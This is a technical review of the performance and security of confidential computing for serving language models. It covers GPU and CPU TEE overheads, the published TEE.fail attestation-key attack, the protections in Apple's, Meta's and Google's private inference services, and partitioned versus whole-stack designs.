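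| Test | GPU | Model | Load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 NVL | Llama2 7B | Range of batch and prompt sizes | 4.4 to 7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Mistral-7B | 10 requests a second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests a second | 17.5% |
| Yin and Wang, default settings | B300 | Qwen3.6-27B | 128 requests at once | 21% |
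| Asad and Grunseid, stock software | B200 | Qwen3-8B | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34 to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, patched software | B200 | Qwen2.5-72B | 1 to 32 requests at once | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid, patched software | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 requests at once | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, patched software | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 requests at once | 2.8 to 3.6% |

The Mozilla figures are higher in the original, at 17.7% and 21.1%, because Wang and colleagues divide the difference by the confidential throughput instead of the ordinary one. Users also waited 22% longer for the first token from Mistral-7B and 28% longer from Qwen3-30B-A3B. In confidential mode, the Qwen service levelled off at 0.84 requests a second with 32 requests in progress, while the ordinary service kept improving up to 40 requests and reached 1.01. For similar machines, Wang and colleagues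 suggest reserving 15 to 25% more capacity as a starting point.

These losses come from communication between the CPU and the GPU and, in larger systems, between GPUs, not from the GPU's arithmetic. Yin and Wang ran 96,000 matrix multiplications in a row on a B300, and confidential mode added 0.1% to the time.

### The cost of each host operation

The CPU starts an operation on the GPU, such as a matrix multiplication, by sending a command called a kernel launch. A language model can need nearly 200 launches for each step, which produces one token for each request in a batch. In confidential mode, every launch goes through an encrypted control channel. Asad and Grunseid found that this raised the time per launch on a B200 from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. With 185 launches per step, this adds about 2.3 milliseconds to each step.

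This agrees well with their test of Qwen3.5-9B on vLLM, a widely used inference program. With eight requests at once, each step took 4.5 milliseconds in ordinary mode and 6.8 in confidential mode, so throughput fell by a third. Encryption used only 0.5% of the CPU's time. The added time per step is roughly fixed, so it matters less with larger batches, which take longer to process and produce more tokens per step.

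The remedy is to send fewer commands. A CUDA graph records a sequence of launches so that the CPU can start them all with one command. Asad and Grunseid tested this with a simplified imitation of a language model that used 181 launches per step. Confidential mode made it 2.41 times slower with separate launches but only 1.04 times slower when a graph covered the whole step. But vLLM splits its graph at every attention layer, so it still needed about 185 launches. Without any graphs, as in PyTorch's default "eager" mode, the real model was 1.94 times slower in confidential mode, at 127 tokens a second instead of 246.

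Copying results back to the CPU can cause a larger loss. Inference software normally prepares the next step while the latest tokens are still being copied from the GPU. In confidential mode, the CPU thread that requests the copy has to wait for it to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. With 64 concurrent requests on Qwen3-8B, the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%, and throughput fell by 39%. Nemotron-3-Super, whose design prevents this overlap in either mode, lost only 1.7 to 2.8%.

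Moving the wait to a separate CPU thread restores the overlap. With this patch, Asad and Grunseid reduced the loss on a single GPU to below 1% in their main test. In a wider test that varied prompt and answer lengths, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

Yin and Wang found the same problem in vLLM on a B300. They compared vLLM's default schedule, which overlaps steps, with a simpler one that finishes each step before starting the next.

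| Schedule | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping (default) | 4,522 tokens a second | 3,550 tokens a second |
| One step at a time | 4,153 tokens a second | 4,104 tokens a second |

With the simpler schedule, confidential mode slows inference by only about 1%. But a customer who switches from an ordinary GPU also loses the faster schedule, so the practical drop is from 4,522 to 4,104, or 9%. Yin and Wang also tried moving the wait to a separate thread, which came within 8% of ordinary speed with 512 simultaneous requests. Most of their results come from single runs, and they lost access to the machine before they could repeat the separate-thread test.

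In their profile of the default schedule, nearly all the lost time came from 1,138 small copies to the GPU, each of which took 44 times as long as usual. Patches that combined some of these copies or reused their memory made little difference, but changing the schedule helped. The copies were probably slow because they were waiting behind other transfers.

### Moving large amounts of data

Transfers between the CPU and GPU are about five times slower in confidential mode. Yin and Wang measured 55 GB a second to a B300 in ordinary mode and 11 GB a second in confidential mode, with nearly the same rates on an older H200. The rates are similar because they depend largely on the CPU, which encrypts the data. Asad and Grunseid found that only about one CPU core at a time encrypted data for each GPU, and that adding threads did not help.

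As GPUs get faster, this fixed overhead takes up a larger share of total time. Yin and Wang report that the same software lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000, a slower Blackwell GPU, and about 26% on a B300.

A model that stays in GPU memory rarely needs large transfers, but a service that moves KV caches to CPU memory and back needs them often. In one test of this kind with Qwen2.5-3B, the time to first token rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds, and the simpler schedule reduced it to 413.

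Loading a model also involves a large transfer. Yin and Wang took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B with the default loader, and 8.4 seconds after spreading the work over eight parallel connections to the GPU. At 11 GB a second, the model's 59 GiB of weights would cross the encrypted link in under six seconds, so the link cannot account for most of the 287 seconds. Yin and Wang attribute the slow loading to confidential mode, but they give no loading time for ordinary mode, so it is unclear how much of the delay the protection causes.

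### The cost of traffic between GPUs

When a model is too large for one GPU, operators often use tensor parallelism, which divides each weight matrix among several GPUs. The GPUs must then add their partial results together in every layer. Blackwell GPUs encrypt this traffic. In Asad and Grunseid's tests on four B200s, encryption reduced the speed of these additions from 185 to 156 GB a second and made small messages between GPUs take about four times as long.

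Unlike kernel-launch overhead, this overhead does not shrink with larger batches, because more requests also produce more traffic. It depends on the share of time the GPUs spend exchanging data. Reading a prompt involves large exchanges that hold up the computation, while generating a token involves small ones. With MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, eight GPUs lost 14.4% of their throughput when answers were 256 tokens long, but only 1.1% in a single run with 2,048 tokens. Repeated runs at the longer length gave the 2.8 to 3.6% losses in the table. The headline loss of 1 to 3% therefore applies to services that write long answers.

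Using fewer GPUs can reduce the loss from confidential mode. On MiniMax-M2.7, four B200s delivered 94% of the throughput of eight, with about half the loss. Another option is to avoid dividing the attention layers among GPUs. Asad and Grunseid did this with Qwen3.5-397B, and the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% as prompts grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. When they divided MiniMax-M2.7's attention layers, the loss rose from 9.0% to 14.5% over the same range.

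Training requires far more of this traffic. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that each training step on four GPUs took about 8 times as long on average with TEEs as without. In data-parallel training, each GPU computes gradients for its share of the examples, and the GPUs then pass these gradients around and add them up. For every transfer, the sender has to encrypt the data and the receiver has to decrypt and check it.

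Asad and Grunseid measured a much smaller slowdown on eight B200s, probably in large part because Blackwell encrypts NVLink in hardware. A training step for a model with 41 billion parameters took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95, a slowdown of 13%. With 8-bit arithmetic the slowdown was 24%, because the computation became faster but the exchanges did not.

Confidential mode slows communication between servers. In ordinary clusters, network cards can read GPU memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through the CPU's memory. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB per second between confidential H100 servers, compared with 40 GB per second between ordinary ones.

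### Using only a CPU

A confidential VM can also run a model without a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues tested Llama2 7B on a 32-core Intel Xeon Gold 6530 with AMX, the CPU's matrix instructions. With prompts of 1,024 tokens and a batch size of 6, SGX reduced throughput by 4.8 to 6.2% and TDX by 5.5 to 10.7%. An unprotected VM lost 1.8 to 5.4% of throughput, so up to half of TDX's loss came from virtualization.

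These losses are relative to the same CPU without protection. A GPU is still much faster, as *SpliTEE*'s tests of a 3-billion-parameter model showed. But a CPU may be fast enough for small models. Chrapek and colleagues compared the time per token with the roughly 200 milliseconds a person takes to read a word, and Llama2 7B took much less.

The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama2 was too large for the memory attached to one processor, so it had to use two, and each token took more than 200 milliseconds. In tests with two processors, TDX's loss rose to between 12 and 24%, and SGX's overhead reached 230%. Both technologies place data poorly when memory is divided between processors, and the hardware has to encrypt everything that passes between the processors.

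Running on a CPU can still be cheaper. At cloud prices, generating text in small batches cost up to twice as much per token on a confidential H100 as on a CPU with TDX. The CPU's cost advantage disappeared at a batch size of 128 or with long prompts. A CPU therefore suits a small model with short prompts and few simultaneous users. Using a CPU also avoids relying on a GPU's newer protections, and the CPU encrypts its memory, which an H100 does not.

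A full application can also run in a confidential VM. Chrapek and colleagues put a document search system, including its database and the small models that rank the results, inside TDX, and it ran 6 to 7% slower.

### What independent analysts could inspect

NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel driver but keeps the GPU's firmware and much of its CUDA software closed. To examine the design, Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University added monitoring code to the open driver, intercepted calls to the closed software, and read the shared memory from the host as an attacker would. They tested a single H100 with a confidential VM on an AMD server.

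Researchers identified six paths by which data moves between the VM and the GPU. On the path for management commands, the driver encrypts the commands but not their headers, which show which command is active and how far each queue has advanced. An attacker on the host could change the queue positions, which might cause the GPU to skip, repeat or reorder commands. How long certain transfers took also revealed something about their size, and the signals that report GPU memory erasure were unprotected.

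None of these findings exposed a prompt or a model's weights. But Gu and colleagues could not verify the most important path, which carries the user's data, the weights and the programs that run on the GPU, because closed-source CUDA software handles it. They could only describe how it should work.

Gu and colleagues also tested the firewall by reading all 4.2 million positions in the GPU's register space. In confidential mode, 1,042 returned a nonzero value. NVIDIA does not document what most of these do, so nobody outside the company can easily tell whether they are harmless. Gu and colleagues reported their security findings to NVIDIA.

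The GPU's protection also depends on the VM, because the VM handles the prompt first and holds the keys. Gu and colleagues list a dozen published studies of weaknesses in AMD SEV and Intel TDX, including TELESCOPE (2026), which leaks data from TDX through the performance counters of a neighbouring processor core. Manufacturers have to fix such flaws with firmware and microcode updates.

### TEE.fail: stolen attestation keys

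An attack published in October 2025 gets around the GPU's protection without breaking the GPU. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device that sits between a server's memory module and its motherboard and records the traffic. They spent less than $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron, while earlier researchers had estimated that such equipment would cost about $170,000.

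The memory traffic is encrypted, but deterministically, so writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Intel's older SGX chips for personal computers did not have this weakness. Intel changed the encryption method to protect up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB, and that change also made this attack possible.

The attack targeted the Intel enclave that certifies a machine's attestation keys. To sign something, the enclave splits a secret number into small pieces and looks up a table entry for each one. With four-bit pieces, for example, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit number takes 64 lookups. The attack has four steps.

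1. The attacker, who controls the operating system, places the table on the memory module with the recording device.
2. The attacker records the ciphertext of every entry as the enclave fills in the table.
3. During signing, the attacker forces each lookup to go to memory instead of the processor's cache, and matches the ciphertext to an entry. This reveals one piece of the secret number.
4. With the whole number and the finished signature, the attacker can calculate the signing key.

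Chuang and colleagues recovered the attestation key from a single signature, on a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign false attestation reports for any software on any computer. An attacker with physical access to one server can therefore impersonate others elsewhere.

They took a genuine NVIDIA GPU report from a different computer and presented it as their own, together with a forged report for the VM, so they did not need to steal a key from a GPU. A language model application then passed both checks while running without any TEE protection. The application used dstack, Phala Network's software for confidential VMs, which Yin and Wang also used in their benchmarks.

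AMD's processors were vulnerable to the same kind of recording. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program in a confidential VM on AMD's Zen 5, even though a new feature of that chip hides the encrypted memory from the host's software.

Neither manufacturer treats this as a flaw it has to fix. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope. Intel (2025) takes the same position, as it did on Wiretap and Battering RAM, two earlier attacks on DDR4 servers. Intel also indicated to Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption on existing chips.

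NVIDIA's position is less clear. Its white paper excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" but also aims to stop devices inserted into PCIe or DDR memory connections from leaking data. *TEE.fail* used such a device on DDR memory. That memory belongs to the CPU, so NVIDIA cannot fix the problem alone.

In response, some services accept an attestation only if they can also confirm that the machine is in a secure cloud data centre or that its processor is on a list of known chips. This makes forged reports harder to use, but the customer has to trust the people who guard the building or maintain the list.

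## Why deployed services chose whole-stack protection

Apple, Google and Meta each run a service meant to process users' data without letting the company's staff read it. In all three, the accelerator is part of the protected system and computes on unmasked values. The companies have published more about what they built than about what they rejected, so only some of the reasons for this choice are public.

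### What the companies run

Apple began in 2024 with servers built on its own chips. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* lists among its core requirements that only the user may ever access the data, even during processing, and that none of it may remain after the answer is sent. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a later version that runs on Google's cloud and handles the most demanding tasks. It uses Intel CPUs with TDX, NVIDIA's confidential GPUs and Google's Titan security chip, a combination that Google Cloud confirms. To avoid relying on this hardware alone, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every machine in the fleet and requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data.

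Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), last updated in October 2026, describes a service that summarizes messages and suggests wording. It runs in AMD SEV-SNP confidential VMs with NVIDIA H100s. A user's phone connects through another company's relay, which hides the phone's network address from Meta. The phone checks the VM's attestation against a log kept by Cloudflare before sending any messages. To protect the H100's unencrypted NVLink connections, Meta relies partly on the lack of commercial equipment for tapping such fast links. This protection may not last, since TEE.fail showed that a server's memory can be tapped cheaply.

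Google wanted to use its own accelerators, TPUs, rather than NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, which is the situation researchers designed partitioning for. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), AMD confidential VMs receive the requests and pass them over encrypted channels to a "hardened TPU platform" that runs the model. Google describes this platform's protection as comparable to a typical TEE's. Nobody can open a command shell on it, and it runs only attested software. Google therefore protected the accelerator instead of masking the data. But its servers check one another against reference values that Google keeps internally, so users of the first release had to trust Google and its outside auditor about those values. Google planned to let independent experts inspect the attestation evidence.

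*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, presents a design rather than a running service. *OpenPcc* (2026), a system for serving language models on commodity TEEs, also treats it as a high-level design. The design covers accelerators with and without their own TEE. For those without one, the CPU or hypervisor gives the TEE exclusive access to the accelerator, or the operator treats the entire VM as the TEE. Data then reaches the accelerator unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is not completely secure. They assume that inference needs full access to the inputs and weights. *Slalom* shows that this assumption is too strong for the accelerator's share of the work, since a GPU can multiply inputs it cannot read.

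Other companies sell the same kind of protection to businesses. Microsoft's Azure rents the confidential H100s that Chrapek and colleagues used in their benchmarks. Cohere, which develops language models, runs its Model Vault Encrypted service in a confidential VM. NVIDIA publishes a reference architecture for model developers that want to deliver encrypted weights to a customer's own servers. Researchers invented weight disguises for this same setting.

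The closest production system to partitioning is STIP, which served a shuffled 70-billion-parameter model for three months, apparently without an enclave.

### Putting the speeds on one scale

Research on partitioning usually reports how much faster a split is than a slow TEE. Benchmarks of confidential GPUs report how much slower they are than a fast, unprotected GPU. To compare the two, suppose that the TEE alone takes *k* times as long as an unprotected GPU, and that a split is *s* times as fast as the TEE. The split then takes *k*/*s* times as long as the GPU. If confidential mode costs the GPU a fraction *f* of its throughput, the confidential GPU takes 1/(1 − *f*) times as long. The split is therefore faster only if

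*s* > *k*(1 − *f*).

In *SpliTEE*'s tests of a 3-billion-parameter model, the unprotected GPU was 14 times as fast as the TEE (*k* = 14). If confidential mode reduces the GPU's speed by 10%, a split has to be 12.6 times as fast as the TEE to match it. Even with the 39% loss that Asad and Grunseid measured with unpatched software, a split has to be 8.5 times as fast. *SpliTEE*'s masked split was less than twice as fast. These figures come from different models and machines, but the gap is too wide for those differences to explain.

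Memory speed limits how much a split can speed up text generation. Chen and colleagues compare an Nvidia H20 with a typical server CPU. The GPU does arithmetic about 120 times as fast (the CPU figure evidently leaves out AMX), but it reads its memory only 8 times as fast. When a model writes an answer for a few users, both processors spend most of their time reading memory, so even a split with no overhead would be only about 8 times as fast as the TEE alone.

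Performance is therefore a good explanation of why services that can obtain confidential GPUs chose whole-stack protection, but it could not have been the reason in 2018, when no confidential GPUs were on sale.

### Keeping the existing inference software

The best-documented reason is that whole-stack protection lets companies keep using their existing software. Google says Private AI Compute uses its existing model-serving system, which handles millions of queries a second. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* tells customers that "code runs normally" inside a confidential VM.

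A split would conflict with this software in ways that are easy to identify, although any estimate of the disruption is partly conjecture. Inference programs such as vLLM get much of their speed from keeping intermediate values on the GPU. For example, a fused attention kernel is a single GPU program that does all the steps of attention one block at a time in the chip's small, fast memory. A *Slalom*-style split has to break up this program because the softmax runs in the enclave.

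Batching makes masking harder because the serving program adds new requests to the batch and removes finished ones after almost every step. Each token needs its own unused random values for each group of projections, so the enclave has to match masks to a batch that changes every few milliseconds. The KV cache is also hard to divide. vLLM stores it in small blocks on the GPU and lets requests that begin with the same text share blocks. If attention stays in the enclave, the cache has to move there too, and the developer has to write new code to manage it.

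Mixture-of-experts models add two problems for partitioning. In these models, each token passes through only a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight per token. An unblinding factor works for only one weight matrix, and the enclave cannot predict which experts a token will need, so it has to keep a supply of factors for all 128. Masking the numbers also leaves the choice of experts visible to the GPU, and that choice depends on the text.

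Whole-stack protection also takes some engineering, but the hardware maker does most of it once for all customers. In their survey of accelerator TEEs, Wang and colleagues counted 9,612 lines of code for confidential computing in NVIDIA's driver. The customer's part of the work can be as small as Asad and Grunseid's scheduling patch.

### Whether the operator may see the weights

*Slalom*'s masks leave the model's weights readable on the GPU. Google and Meta run their own models, so the need to keep weights secret does not explain why they protect the whole stack. Secrecy matters more when a developer rents another company's machines, as Apple does from Google.

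With whole-stack protection, the developer can store the weights in encrypted form and release the key only to approved code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the exchange:

1. The VM creates a temporary pair of keys and includes the public one in its attestation report.
2. The developer's key server checks the report.
3. The key server encrypts the key for the weights with the VM's public key and sends it back.
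4. The VM decrypts the key and then the weights, inside its protected memory.

They also cite a RAND report that strongly recommends confidential computing, using a TEE that resists physical attacks, for models whose theft would be especially dangerous. After TEE.fail, it is hard to argue that current server CPUs resist such attacks. Still, disguising the weights instead has a worse record, since researchers have broken most published disguises with software alone.

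### Auditing the trusted code

The audit of WhatsApp's service suggests that much of the difficulty of auditing comes from things other than program size, though a small enclave program should still be easier to audit than a whole VM. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the security company Trail of Bits found 28 issues before launch, eight of them of high severity.

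One flaw was that the VM loaded configuration files after the hardware had computed its attestation hash. An insider at Meta could have used a setting in these files to load a malicious program without changing the hash. Another flaw was that the attestation report contained no fresh random value from the user's phone. An attacker who broke into one VM and stole its keys could have replayed its old report indefinitely and posed as the service from any computer. The phone also accepted the firmware's own report of its security patch level, when it should have checked AMD's signed certificate.

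Meta fixed 16 of the issues completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed. The flaws described here concern startup and attestation, so a partitioned system with a confidential VM as its trusted side would have to avoid them too.

One advantage of partitioning is that it can leave the GPU driver outside the enclave, because the GPU is untrusted anyway. Whole-stack protection puts all of NVIDIA's kernel driver inside the confidential VM, and Wang and colleagues found that the driver has 1.4 million lines of code. But with partitioning, auditors have to check the masking protocol, and several published protocols contained errors.

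Both approaches still depend on the hardware. NCC Group (2025) also reviewed WhatsApp's service and found that the service's guarantees depend mainly on AMD and NVIDIA technologies that are fairly new and have "imperfect track records".

### A worked choice for an 8B model

Suppose a cloud provider wants to host an 8-billion-parameter language model for a developer who owns the weights. The table compares whole-stack protection with a *Slalom*-style split that masks the projections and keeps attention in the TEE. The hardware for whole-stack protection follows NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces*. Cohere's *Security Model* lists message sizes and timing among the things an observer can still see.

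| | Confidential VM with confidential GPU | Masked split with ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware needed | Server with TDX or SEV-SNP, GPU with confidential mode, validated firmware | Server with TDX or SEV-SNP, any fast GPU, large store for unblinding factors |
| Code changed | Attestation and key release; scheduling patches for full speed | Attestation, every projection, attention, KV cache, mask preparation |
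| What the cloud provider sees | Message sizes and timing | The same, plus the weights and masked inputs |
| What the developer sees | No prompts or answers, provided the audited code sends none | The same |
| What the user sees | Their own prompts and answers | The same |
| Expected speed, compared with an unprotected GPU | 61 to 66% with stock software, about 99% with patches | Roughly an eighth, while prepared masks last |
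| If the CPU's TEE is broken | Prompts, answers and weights are exposed | Prompts and answers are exposed, and checks on the GPU become worthless; the provider already had the weights |

The estimate of an eighth comes from *SpliTEE*'s smaller model and leaves out the preparation of exact masks. Preparing them for Llama-3-8B takes 7.5 billion multiplications per token, each followed by an addition. Chen and colleagues put a server CPU at about 1.2 trillion operations a second, so it could prepare masks for at most 80 tokens a second. Without patches, a confidential B200 running a 9-billion-parameter model for eight users produced nearly 1,200 tokens a second.

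Preparing masks overnight would not be enough to keep up with the B200. Ten hours of preparation would produce masks for about 2.9 million tokens and fill 17 terabytes. At the B200's speed, the service would use them all in about 40 minutes.

For this provider, the split makes sense only if confidential GPUs are unavailable or too expensive. Even then, running the model entirely on the CPU would be simpler if there were few users, and it would also hide the weights.

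### GPUs without a TEE

Many data centres lack confidential GPUs. Xue and colleagues point out that older models such as the A100 are still fast and will remain in use for years. Replacing them early is expensive and wasteful. Confidential GPUs also work only with certain CPUs, and a data centre with accelerators from several makers would need the protections on all of them to work together.

Wang and colleagues' survey supports this concern. Of the 44 accelerators that researchers had used in their designs, 34 did not support attestation. Only Huawei, Graphcore and NVIDIA had built complete attestation into their devices. The sample includes many old and simulated chips, so it probably understates what a buyer can get today. Google Cloud now offers confidential VMs with NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 in preview, which extends the choice beyond the most expensive data-centre GPUs.

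Partitioning also reduces dependence on a single supplier. A customer with a confidential GPU has to trust NVIDIA's closed firmware, while a customer who uses masks and checks does not need to trust the GPU and can buy it from any supplier. This is a serious advantage for input privacy and integrity, but it does not extend to the weights.

Integrity checks could be useful in decentralized computing markets, where strangers rent out their GPUs and may be tempted to run a cheaper model than the buyer paid for. Chen and colleagues designed VeriAttn for a similar setting, edge clouds that combine third-party machines with many kinds of GPU. It works with any GPU as long as the machine's CPU has a TEE.

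But sellers in such a market have physical access to their own machines, which TEE.fail requires. A seller with a stolen attestation key could fake the enclave and all its checks. The checks are therefore better suited to catching ordinary cheating on low-value requests than to protecting valuable ones. For open models, buyers could instead use *Maverick* or zero-knowledge proofs, neither of which depends on the seller's hardware.

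### Bringing NPUs into the TEE

Phones have seemed well suited to partitioning because their TEEs traditionally could not use an accelerator. Many phones have a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip designed for neural networks, but it is normally outside the TEE. Recent designs move it into the TEE, at least temporarily.

*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) runs a whole language model in Arm's TrustZone. In a first test without an accelerator, the CPU of a small Rockchip computer took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt with Llama-3-8B. Before that, the system needed 11.6 seconds to start up, reserve 8 GB of protected memory, and load and decrypt the weights. Reserving the memory permanently would avoid part of this delay, but it would take up at least a third of a phone's memory, since even expensive phones have at most 24 GB.

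TZ-LLM loads the weights in the order the model uses them, so the first layers can start computing while later ones are still loading. After answering a prompt, it frees the memory in reverse order and, if there is room, keeps the first layers loaded for the next prompt.

TZ-LLM splits the NPU driver so that the TEE and the unprotected system can share the NPU. The full driver, about 60,000 lines of code, stays in the unprotected system, where it schedules jobs and manages power. When the model's job is due to run, the full driver hands the NPU to a driver of about 1,000 lines inside the TEE. The smaller driver blocks access from outside and starts the job. Moving the NPU between two complete drivers would take 32 milliseconds each time.

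The NPU processed the prompt 12.5 times as fast as the CPU and generated text 1.3 times as fast. Compared with an unprotected system that used the same loading method, TZ-LLM increased the average time to the first token by 5.2 to 28.3% and slowed text generation by 1.3 to 4.9%. TZ-LLM needs no masks or disguises and runs quantized models unchanged, which many weight disguises do not allow. This greatly weakens the case for partitioning on phones, though the evidence comes from one development board.

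*SecNPU*, by Peng, Yang and colleagues, addresses NPUs that connect to a CPU over PCIe and have their own memory. Earlier designs encrypt this memory, but the encryption depends on each block's address, which changes when data moves from the CPU to the NPU. Recomputing the security data took 60 to 75% of the startup time, and communication with the CPU took about 40% of the time for generating text. SecNPU adds a small table that translates the addresses, so the existing security data stays valid, and transfers that data while the model reads the prompt.

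In simulation, SecNPU was 1.22 to 1.51 times as fast as earlier NPU TEEs, and it added 1.63% to the chip's area and 6.6% to its power use. Those speedups don't measure its slowdown relative to an unprotected NPU. SecNPU also requires a new chip, whereas TZ-LLM runs on existing hardware if the device's maker allows changes to the software inside TrustZone.
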